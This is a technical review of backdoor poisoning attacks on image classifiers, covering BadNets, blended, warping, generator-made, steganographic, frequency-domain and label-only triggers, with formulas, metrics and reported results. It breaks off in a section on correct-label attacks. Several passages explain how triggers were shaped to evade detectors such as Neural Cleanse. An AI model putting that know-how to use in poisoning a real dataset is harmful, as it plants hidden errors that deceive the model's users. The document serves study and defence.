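# Backdoor Attacks on Image Classifiers and Their Detection in the Computer Vision Literature

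## What a backdoor attack on an image classifier is

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier before anyone uses it, so that it works normally on ordinary images but gives an answer chosen by the attacker when a particular pattern appears in the image. The pattern is called the trigger, the chosen answer is the target class, and the hidden behaviour is the backdoor, or "trojan" in some papers. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but read any stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit. The first demonstrations date from 2017 and include Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets*.

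### How a second rule gets into the network

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a list of probabilities, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Between input and output lie layers of simple arithmetic, and a very large number of adjustable weights determines what those layers compute. Training sets the weights. It starts from images with known labels and adjusts the weights to shrink a loss, which measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. For $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for

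$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$ and $L$ is the loss on one image. An exact minimum is out of reach in practice, so engineers settle for a good approximate one and then measure accuracy on images that they kept out of training.

Nothing in that formula refers to what an image shows. Any regularity that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not a person would think it relevant. Suppose an attacker stamps a small white square onto some pictures of cats, ships and trucks and labels all of them "airplane". The sum now has two parts, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it:

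$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),t\big).$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $T$ is the trigger function, which adds the trigger to an image. The first part falls as the network gets better at ordinary recognition, and the second falls as it learns to output "airplane" whenever the square is present. Reducing one barely interferes with reducing the other, because clean images do not contain the square and a large network has enough capacity to learn both rules. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with one network that classifies images normally, another that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker has to reproduce this behavior in a single network whose architecture the user has chosen, and training on poisoned data finds weights that do so. *Backdoor Learning* (Li,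 Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the effect to the "excessive learning ability" of deep networks, but also lists what happens inside the model when a trigger appears as an open question.

For a stamped patch the trigger function is simple. With a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$ that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere,

$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot v,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Other trigger functions blend a faint picture over the whole image or bend its geometry slightly. With a sample-specific trigger, the pixel pattern differs from image to image.

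### The poisoned set

If the attacker alters or relabels $M$ of the $N$ training images, the poisoning rate is $\rho=M/N$. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 500 images. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones instead of by the total, so a rate of 1% barely changes but a rate of 10% becomes 11.1%.

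In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images come from other classes and are falsely labelled as the target class. In a clean-label attack, every label stays correct, so the attacker can plant the trigger only in images that belong to the target class. Someone who inspects the data will not find a cat labelled "airplane". This weakens the attack, because the network can classify a genuine airplane from its content alone and learns to rely less on the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which the attacker falsifies labels but leaves every training image unchanged.

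A poisoning rate that is small over the whole dataset can be large within one class, so Guo and colleagues also define the share of poisoned images among all those with a given label. In the CIFAR-10 example, a dirty-label attacker adds 500 mislabeled images to the 5,000 real airplanes, so about 9% of the images labeled "airplane" are poisoned. A clean-label attacker who alters 500 of the real airplanes poisons 10% of them. Detectors that examine one class at a time work with these higher rates.

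### Measuring the attack and the defence

The attacker has two aims. The first is high clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{CA}=\Pr\big[\hat y(x)=y\big],$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one. A model that fails here never gets into use. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who orders a model from an outside trainer, tests it on private images and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. A backdoored model can pass that test, because the user's images do not contain the trigger.

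The second aim is a high attack success rate, the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\big[\hat y(T(x))=t\;\big|\;y\neq t\big].$$

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, with 1,000 in each class. When the target class is "airplane", 9,000 test images belong to other classes. If the attacker adds the trigger to all 9,000 and the model classifies 8,910 of them as airplanes, the attack success rate is 8,910/9,000, or 99%.

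Papers differ on whether the attack success rate includes the condition $y\neq t$, which excludes test images that already belong to the target class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) includes it, as do Guo and colleagues, but the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers all test images. If the target class is airplane on CIFAR-10, the second version counts correctly classified airplanes as successful attacks. This barely changes the rate for a strong attack (99.1% instead of 99%, if the model gets every airplane right), but a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. Readers comparing residual success rates after a defence therefore need to know whether each rate includes images from the target class.

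A low attack success rate does not mean that the model now gives the right answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a shared test platform, also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true class. Suppose a defence brings the attack success rate down to 5% and robust accuracy is 70%. The remaining quarter of the triggered images then go to some third, wrong class. Wu and colleagues also use a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate,

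$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1\big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defence causes. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 on this scale, so a value of 0.55 is close to failure.

Detectors need separate measures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images, or backdoored models, that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. Because poisoned images are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. A detector that catches 95% of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flags 5% of the 49,500 clean ones produces 475 correct alarms and 2,475 false ones, so about five in six of the images it discards are clean. That may be tolerable when the only effect is a slightly smaller training set, but much less so when the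 detector rejects a customer's photograph.

### Adversarial examples and poisoning without a trigger

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a test image with a small change computed to make an honestly trained model misclassify it. The attacker does not interfere with training, and Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". Li and colleagues add that an adversarial attacker usually has to query the model many times to compute the change, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger beforehand and can reuse it immediately.

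A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes a model nobody has tampered with to misclassify many different images. It behaves much like a backdoor trigger, and the two can be distinguished only by the model's history. If a detector looks for small changes with a large effect, finding one therefore does not prove that somebody planted it.

Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. The 2023 edition of the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, lists availability poisoning and targeted poisoning separately from backdoor poisoning. Availability poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, which a routine accuracy check will usually expose. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few particular images that the attacker chose in advance and does not alter. Such an attack can stay hidden, but it affects only those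 images, while a backdoor works on anything the attacker can put the trigger on.

### What attackers control and where defenders can look

How much an attacker can do depends on what the user takes from outside. Li and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| The user takes from outside | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | The data once received, the training procedure, the model and the handling of incoming images |
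| A training service | The training data and the training procedure | The finished model and the handling of incoming images |
| A finished model | The training data, the training procedure and the model itself | The handling of incoming images, and the model too if the user has its files |

An attack that needs only the first row's powers is called a poison-only attack, and it also works in the other two rows. The order is reversed for defences. Anyone can use a method that needs only the incoming image, but someone who downloaded a finished model can't use one that inspects training images. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) also lists direct changes to a model's weights or architecture, which leave no trace in the training data.

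Defenders can look for a backdoor in three places. The first is the training set, where a detector tries to find the poisoned images before anyone relies on a model trained on them. Many such detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes from an image in its inner layers. They depend on latent separability, the tendency of the features of poisoned and clean images with the same label to form distinct groups. Guo and colleagues expect dirty-label poison to fail against anyone who checks the labels, unless the poisoning rate is very small.

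Defenders can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. One common method is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small image change that sends many images to one class. Some defenders can read the model's weights (a white-box setting), while others can only submit images and see the outputs (a black-box setting).

Lastly, a detector can check each image as the classifier receives it. This check has to be fast, since a car cannot wait long for a result on a road sign. Besides using detection at these points, a defender may train the model in a way that resists poisoned data, or try to repair a suspect model without first establishing that it has a backdoor.

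Most of these methods need a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call this a standard assumption. It is easier to meet in a laboratory, where the experimenter poisoned the images, than with pictures scraped from the web.

### The datasets and the conferences

Five image collections recur throughout the field. The sizes below come from Li and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues.

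| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Image size in pixels | 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 28 × 28 | 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 500 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 32 × 32 (resized) | 392 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced subset of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 224 × 224 (resized) | 12,812 |

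Li and colleagues give 34,799 training images for GTSRB; the missing 4,410 are probably a validation set that some versions split off. The datasets also differ in difficulty. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same small network (PreAct-ResNet18) with ordinary training reached 93.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. Results on the small sets may not carry over to larger ones, and Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Some authors use subsets of ImageNet because training on all of it takes a lot of computation.

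Much of this work appears at conferences, which in computer science publish peer-reviewed papers as journals do in other fields. The three main computer vision conferences are CVPR (Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition), held every year, ICCV (International Conference on Computer Vision), held in odd years, and ECCV (European Conference on Computer Vision), held in even years. VisionBib, an online bibliography of computer vision, lists 152 titles with the word "backdoor", including a few duplicates, and many concern object detection, video or image generation instead of classification. Other backdoor papers appear at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR or security conferences such as USENIX Security. Abad and colleagues drew their 183 papers almost entirely from nine conferences in these areas. The nine include CVPR but not ICCV or ECCV, so their figures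 cover only part of the vision literature.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of the evidence comes from authors who test their own methods. This can be enough for an attack, because one careful success proves that the attack is possible in that setting. A defence needs more evidence, because it is supposed to hold against attackers who have read about it, and an experiment covers only the attacks that its authors chose to run. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Li and colleagues judged that later adaptive attacks had got past almost all the empirical defences of their time.

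In an independent re-test, someone other than a method's inventor chooses the settings and the methods to compare it with. Wu and colleagues built their platform because new methods had typically been compared with only a few older ones, on few models and datasets. A re-test can show whether a published advantage holds when all the methods are tested under the same conditions, though it still relies on known attacks. Blind contests are stricter because the organisers hide which models have backdoors, so nobody can tune a detector to the answers.

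Researchers test whether laboratory results hold under conditions closer to real use. A sticker on a real sign has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, and a backdoor in a downloaded model has to survive the new owner's further training. If an attack fails, the result applies only to the triggers and conditions tested.

Only a proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. A certified defence guarantees that no trigger within a stated limit, such as a maximum size for the image change, can alter the model's prediction. The guarantee holds only within that limit and under the proof's assumptions. Li and colleagues considered those assumptions usually unmet in practice, and found certified defences generally weaker in use than empirical ones.

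## Attack experiments with false labels: from visible patches to invisible triggers

In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned image links the trigger directly to the target class, so even a crude trigger works. The attacks that followed BadNets therefore kept the false labels and changed the trigger, and each removed something that detectors of its time relied on. Almost all the figures below come from the attacks' inventors, whose claims of evading detection apply only to the detectors they tested.

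### A patch in the corner

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST digits and a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy after training on clean data. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner. That corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so a clean digit could not set off the backdoor. They picked training images at random, added triggered copies with false labels to the training set, and retrained the network. They tried the single pixel with all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits.

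They then gave each digit its own false label, the next digit up. The network now had to recognise the digit and add one, so a rule such as "the pixel means 5" was no longer enough. It gave the false label for more than 99% of triggered images, while its clean error (0.48%) stayed slightly below that of the honestly trained network (0.50%). Some of its first-layer filters had specialised in recognising the trigger. When Gu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

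For a more realistic test, they used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and Faster R-CNN, a network that first locates objects in a picture and then classifies them. The network sorted signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and they falsely labelled stop signs bearing it as speed limit signs.

| Sticker | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
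|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

With the bomb sticker, the network lost 2.9 points of accuracy overall but 12 points on speed-limit signs, the target class. A buyer might have become suspicious after checking each class separately, but probably not from the average alone. A sticker also covers part of the sign, which could cause errors without any backdoor. To separate this effect from the backdoor's, Gu and colleagues trained another network to give a random wrong answer when the yellow square was present. It classified 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly, against 82.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also photographed one real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95%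 confidence.

Gu and colleagues' last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. The old target class no longer exists, so the damage appears only as lost accuracy. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. This lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, about 25 points below the network without the backdoor, and accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

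In 2017, when there were no established backdoor detectors, BadNets showed that a model can pass an accuracy check and still contain a backdoor.

### A faint picture over the whole image

Anyone who looks through the training images can spot a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made the trigger fainter and also weakened the attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training set and can only slip a few images into it. Their blended trigger mixes a picture $k$ into the whole image:

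$$T(x)=\alpha\,k+(1-\alpha)\,x.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, the trigger contributes one-fifth of each pixel's value. Chen and colleagues used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a picture of random noise as $k$. At this strength, the cartoon is visible, like a watermark, but the noise is hard to notice. The attacker can use a low $\alpha$ for the training images, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one to activate the backdoor later.

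The experiments used a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. With 115 noise-blended images at $\alpha=0.2$ in the training set, the attack succeeded on 97.43% of test images blended at $\alpha=0.5$, where half of every pixel is noise. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned images. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the network's confidence exceeded 85%. When the test images were blended at 0.2, the same model gave the target class for 53.74% of them, and at 0.1 for 1.83%. Raising the success rate at 0.2 above 90% took 1,154 poisoned images. The cartoon needed fewer, as 577 images blended at only 0.02 produced a success rate of 99.89% on test images blended at 0.2.

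The 115 added images are only about 0.02% of the dataset, but they make up roughly a fifth of the images under the target name, given an average of about 470 frames per person. The share within the class is more informative than the share of the whole dataset because the training procedure drew 90 images per person in each pass.

Earlier work on poisoning had mostly dealt with attackers who corrupt a large part of the data and damage the model's overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues removed both of those warning signs. They also tried a simple outlier test that discards the 5% of training images farthest from the average image. It removed none of the poisoned images in the two attack variants they tested, one built on noisy copies of a single face and the other on faintly blended glasses. (Real glasses worn in front of a camera worked as a trigger too, though less reliably.)

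Another possible defence is to take a network that somebody else trained on clean faces and train only its last layer on the suspect data. This made things much harder for the cartoon attack, which then needed 1,154 images to reach a success rate of 92.70%. But the defence apparently helped the noise-pattern attack, which reached 99.86% with 11 images.

### Bending the image

Patches and blended pictures both add something that does not belong in the photograph. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, moved the existing pixels instead, on the theory that people are quick to notice foreign content but poor at noticing slight geometric distortion. Their trigger is a warp:

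$$T(x)=\mathcal W(x,M),\qquad M=\phi\big(\uparrow(s\,\psi(P))\big).$$

For each pixel of the new image, the field $M$ gives the offset to the point in the old image that supplies its colour. To build the field, the attacker draws random shifts $P$ on a coarse $k\times k$ grid, rescales them to an average size of 1 with $\psi$, and multiplies them by a strength $s$. The arrow stands for smooth interpolation from the grid to every pixel, and $\phi$ keeps the field from pointing past the edge of the image. Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$. The attacker applies the same field to every image, but the resulting pixel differences depend on the image's content.

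Ordinary poisoning with warped images gave high success rates, but the networks learned small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches a finished model for an unusually small trigger, could then expose them. Nguyen and Tran responded with a "noise mode", which shows the network other warps and keeps the true label on them. Each training image goes through one of three treatments:

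$$(x,y)\mapsto\begin{cases}(x,\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (\mathcal W(x,M),\,t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (\mathcal W(x,M+\text{noise}),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\end{cases}$$

A network that reacts to any warping makes mistakes on the last group, so it has to learn the attacker's particular warping field. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 10%, which covers only the altered images with false labels. The rate is 30% if all altered images are counted.

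| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under other random warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA (faces, 8 classes) | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The last column shows that noise mode did its job, since a different warp rarely disturbs the classification.

Nguyen and Tran also asked people to tell clean images from triggered ones. The participants mistook 38.6% of WaNet's images for clean ones, compared with 8.7% for patches, 1.4% for blended pictures and 2.3% for a trigger that imitates a reflection. WaNet's trigger was the hardest to see, but the participants still identified about 61% of its images. The paper's word "imperceptible" is therefore too strong, at least for people who know that some images are manipulated.

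According to Nguyen and Tran, all earlier defences assumed that the trigger was a patch. Some detectors look for a small region with a large influence on the prediction. A warped image has no such region, because the distortion covers the whole picture and adds nothing to it.

### Triggers made by a neural network

The attacker in all of these experiments picks a trigger first and trains the classifier on it afterwards. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, an ICCV paper, learned the two together. A second network, the generator $g_\xi$, looks at each image and produces a faint noise pattern to add to it:

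$$T_\xi(x)=x+g_\xi(x),\qquad \lVert g_\xi(x)\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The bound means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The classifier $f_\theta$ and the generator then solve linked problems:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i \tfrac12 L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\tfrac12 L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),t\big),\qquad \xi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\xi\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),t\big).$$

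The classifier minimises the usual two-part loss on clean and triggered images. The generator searches within the bound for the pattern that best pushes the current classifier towards the target class.

Updating the classifier and the generator together at every step proved unstable. Doan and colleagues instead trained the classifier for a fixed number of steps against an unchanged generator, replaced that generator with an improved one, and repeated the cycle. This was enough on MNIST. On the other datasets, the classifier did not regain the accuracy on clean images of a classifier without a backdoor, so they added a final stage that froze the generator and trained only the classifier. The procedure has no ordinary poisoning rate, because the loss includes both a clean and a triggered version of each training batch.

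Doan and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracy matching a normally trained classifier's. The triggers change pixel values by between 1/1000 and 1/200 of their full range. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest of these changes are less than one level, and saving the image might erase part of the trigger.

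LIRA dropped the assumption that a trigger has a fixed form that a person could see or a detector could reconstruct. It did so by giving the attacker full access to the model.

Li, Li and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, also at ICCV in 2021, wanted triggers that vary from image to image without that access. Their attack, known as ISSBA, borrows from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. An encoder network takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns an image that looks almost the same but contains the text. A decoder network learns to read the text back. The two train together on the loss

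$$L_{\text{enc}}=2.0\,L_{\text{pixel}}+1.5\,L_{\text{perceptual}}+0.5\,L_{\text{critic}}+1.5\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first three terms penalise differences between the original and the encoded image, measured pixel by pixel, by a model of perceived similarity, and by another network that scores the encoded images. The last term penalises errors in the recovered text. If $G$ is the trained encoder, the poisoned image is $G(x)$ and the trigger is the difference $G(x)-x$. The encoder hides the same text in every poisoned image, using noise adapted to that image.

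The attacker then hands over the poisoned dataset, and the victim trains on it in the normal way. Li, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of two training sets and used ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, honest training | Clean accuracy, ISSBA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, 200 classes | 85.8% | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| MS-Celeb-1M subset, 100 faces | 97.3% | 96.5% | 100% |

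A poisoning rate of 2% still gave success rates above 95% on both datasets. The attacker does not need clean images from the victim's dataset to train the encoder. An encoder trained on ImageNet achieved a 99.5% success rate on the faces, and one trained on the faces achieved 99.4% on ImageNet.

Whether a trigger is invisible again depends on the measure. In the encoded images from the ImageNet subset, the largest change to a pixel averaged 83 on the 0–255 scale, against 23 for the faint patch that Li, Li and colleagues used as a comparison. They argue that the encoded images still look natural, while the faint patch stands out against a dark background. They support this with sample images, not with a test on people like Nguyen and Tran's.

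ISSBA was designed to violate an assumption that its inventors found in most defences of the time, that every poisoned image contains the same trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that makes the model assign any image to the target class. Other detectors look for a region that influences the prediction in many images, or overlay other pictures on a suspect image and check whether the prediction stays the same. All of these methods become unreliable if a pattern that works on one image has no effect on others.

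Li, Li and colleagues tested whether that condition held by adding to each image a trigger computed for a different one. The success rate dropped from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, which fits the theory, but stayed at 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that aligned faces resemble each other enough for the trigger to carry over. Neural Cleanse still failed to recover a meaningful pattern from the face model, even though its triggers worked across images, so variation between images cannot be the whole reason it failed. Spreading the trigger over the whole picture may matter as much.

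### Changing frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, put the trigger into this representation. Their attack, FTrojan, appeared at ECCV in 2022. A later attack of the same kind, *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024), uses the discrete cosine transform $\mathcal D$, which turns an image into a table of wave strengths. The attacker chooses some positions $\nu$ in the table, adds an amount $\delta$ at each, and converts the result back into an image:

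$$T(x)=\mathcal D^{-1}\big(\mathcal D(x)+\delta_\nu\big).$$

The effect on the pixels follows from the definition of the transform. In an $n\times n$ image, raising the strength of the wave at position $(p,q)$ by $\delta$, with $p$ and $q$ both above zero, changes the pixel in row $u$ and column $v$ by

$$\frac{2\delta}{n}\cos\frac{\pi(2u+1)p}{2n}\cos\frac{\pi(2v+1)q}{2n}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 32, so increasing one wave by 32 changes each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. This change is practically invisible to a person, but it is spread across the whole picture, and a network can add up the regular pattern over a thousand pixels.

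FTrojan thus undermined the assumption that a trigger is concentrated in one place or stands out in the pixels. Wang and colleagues report that the attack had a high success rate on several datasets with little loss of clean accuracy, and that it evaded or seriously weakened the leading defences of the time.

The obvious defence is to look for the trigger in the image's frequency spectrum. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), presented at ICCV, did this for earlier attacks, many of which leave strong high-frequency traces. Wang and colleagues anticipated this defence and tested FTrojan against several frequency-based defences, which it also withstood. They designed those defences themselves, so the test is weaker than an independent one. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* notes that a careless frequency trigger can be invisible in the image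 but conspicuous in the spectrum, so it also limits the distance between the clean and poisoned spectra.

### False labels on untouched images

All the attacks above alter some training images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* showed that false labels alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. A company that collects its own photographs and sends them out for labelling could therefore still be attacked, even though the labellers cannot change the pictures. An attack from 2022 had already used only false labels, but it worked on models that assign several labels to one picture. Its trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, which the attacker could not easily add to a new photograph.

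The 2024 attack uses a property that some clean images have by chance. The attacker takes the $3\times3$ pixels in the bottom-right corner and computes a score from them,

$$g(x)=\sum_{c}\big\langle K,\,x^{(c)}_{\text{corner}}\big\rangle,$$

where $K$ is a $3\times3$ grid of random weights, $c$ runs over the colour channels, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The 5% of training images with the highest scores get the target class as their label. A network that trains on these labels can lower its loss by learning that a high corner score means the target class. The score is deliberately simple, so that the network finds this rule before any other that fits the false labels.

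After training, the attacker can wait for photographs that score highly by nature or can make them. The smallest change that raises $g$ by a given amount consists of adding a multiple of $K$ to the corner, so a made trigger affects nine pixels. The paper measures the two routes separately:

| Dataset and network | Success on images with a naturally high score | Success on images the attacker modified |
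|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

(For MNIST the square was $16\times16$, because the corners of most digits are blank.) Without a backdoor these rates would be about 10%. They are well below those of the other attacks. When 2% of the images were selected instead of 5%, most of the modified images failed. Optimising $K$ instead of drawing it at random made modified images more effective but natural images less effective.

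The attack is also easier to notice than *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* suggests. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy from a higher poisoning rate as slight, but images with naturally high scores are part of the ordinary test set, so each one that the backdoor misclassifies lowers clean accuracy. If about 5% of the test images from other classes have high scores, as in the training set, and ResNet20 assigns 89.9% of them to the target class, these errors alone affect about 4% of the whole test set.

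The labels are another clue. Five per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 2,500 images. About a tenth of these probably belong to the target class already, which leaves about 2,250 false labels beside 5,000 correct ones. About three in ten images labelled "frog", the target class in these tests, would therefore be mislabelled. A reviewer who sampled that class would soon find them, but one who sampled the whole dataset might attribute them to careless labelling.

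The attack poisons a dataset without manipulating its pictures, so filters that look for an added pattern in the training images have nothing to find. However, the experiments did not include any backdoor defences, and the paper concedes that elaborate data augmentation (random alterations of the images during training) could destroy the rule.

### Who trains the model

The success rates in these papers look comparable but describe attackers with different powers.

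| Attack | Poison-only? | What the attacker does besides changing the training data |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes in principle | In the original tests, adjusted some training settings and, for the strengthened transfer attack, the weights |
| Blended trigger | Yes | Nothing |
| WaNet | No | Runs the training, including noise mode |
| LIRA | No | Runs the training and fits the trigger to the model |
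| ISSBA | Yes | Prepares an encoder separately |
| FTrojan | Yes | Nothing, since the trigger is a fixed way of editing images |
| Clean-image attack | Yes | Nothing, and changes only the labels |

BadNets works without the extra powers that its inventors gave the attacker. When Li, Li and colleagues put a patch on 10% of their ImageNet subset and trained normally, the attack success rate was 99.7%.

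The literature often blurs these differences. Doan and colleagues give their attacker full access to the model and say that earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues', assumed the same attacker, but Chen and colleagues' attacker knows nothing about the model. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* makes the opposite mistake and lists Doan and colleagues' LIRA among attacks in which the attacker can only supply data.

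The distinction affects which defences an experiment can test. Nguyen and Tran left out every defence that cleans the training data, because their victim receives only a trained model. To test whether a data filter catches WaNet, an experimenter first has to turn WaNet into a poison-only attack by putting fixed warped images into a dataset, and the result depends on how they handle the noise images.

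Different papers also use the same name for different triggers. The "Blended Attack" trigger in the ISSBA comparison was a faint white square of $20\times20$ pixels in one corner, rather than a picture spread over the whole image. Neural Cleanse recovered something like that square, but this is little evidence of how it would do against Chen and colleagues' original trigger.

### Attacks that remain in use as tests

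Researchers still use the oldest attack as a baseline. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) stamped a white $3\times3$ square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The attack success rate ranged from 96.67% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than one.

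None of their three models was a neural network. Two of them, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, do little more than compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each class. If models this simple can learn the patch, the backdoor does not depend on the large capacity of deep networks, and stopping BadNets alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

BackdoorBench, the shared platform that Wu and colleagues built, includes LIRA, an attack with a less visible trigger. Its *attack.LIRA* module trains the generator and classifier together, then freezes the generator, continues training the classifier alone, and saves the result for testing defences. Because the attacker controls training, as in the original attack, a good score against LIRA is evidence about defences for finished models and incoming images, but not about filters for poisoned datasets.

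## Attack experiments with correct labels

False labels can expose an attack even if nobody inspects the whole dataset. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put 100 mislabelled, triggered images into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and sorted the whole training set by that classifier's loss. Checking the 300 images with the highest loss revealed about 20 of the poisoned ones. Correct labels remove this clue. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had been altered but correctly labelled.

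### Why the network ignores the trigger

A triggered airplane labelled "airplane" still has wings, so the network can do without the trigger. The usual training loss for one image is $L=-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Its slope with respect to $z_t$, the network's raw score for that class, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=-(1-p_t).$$

If the network gives the triggered airplane image a 99% probability of being an airplane based on its content, the remaining push is 0.01. If it gives a triggered cat mislabelled as an airplane a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, or 99 times as large. The network therefore learns very little about the trigger from the correctly labelled image.

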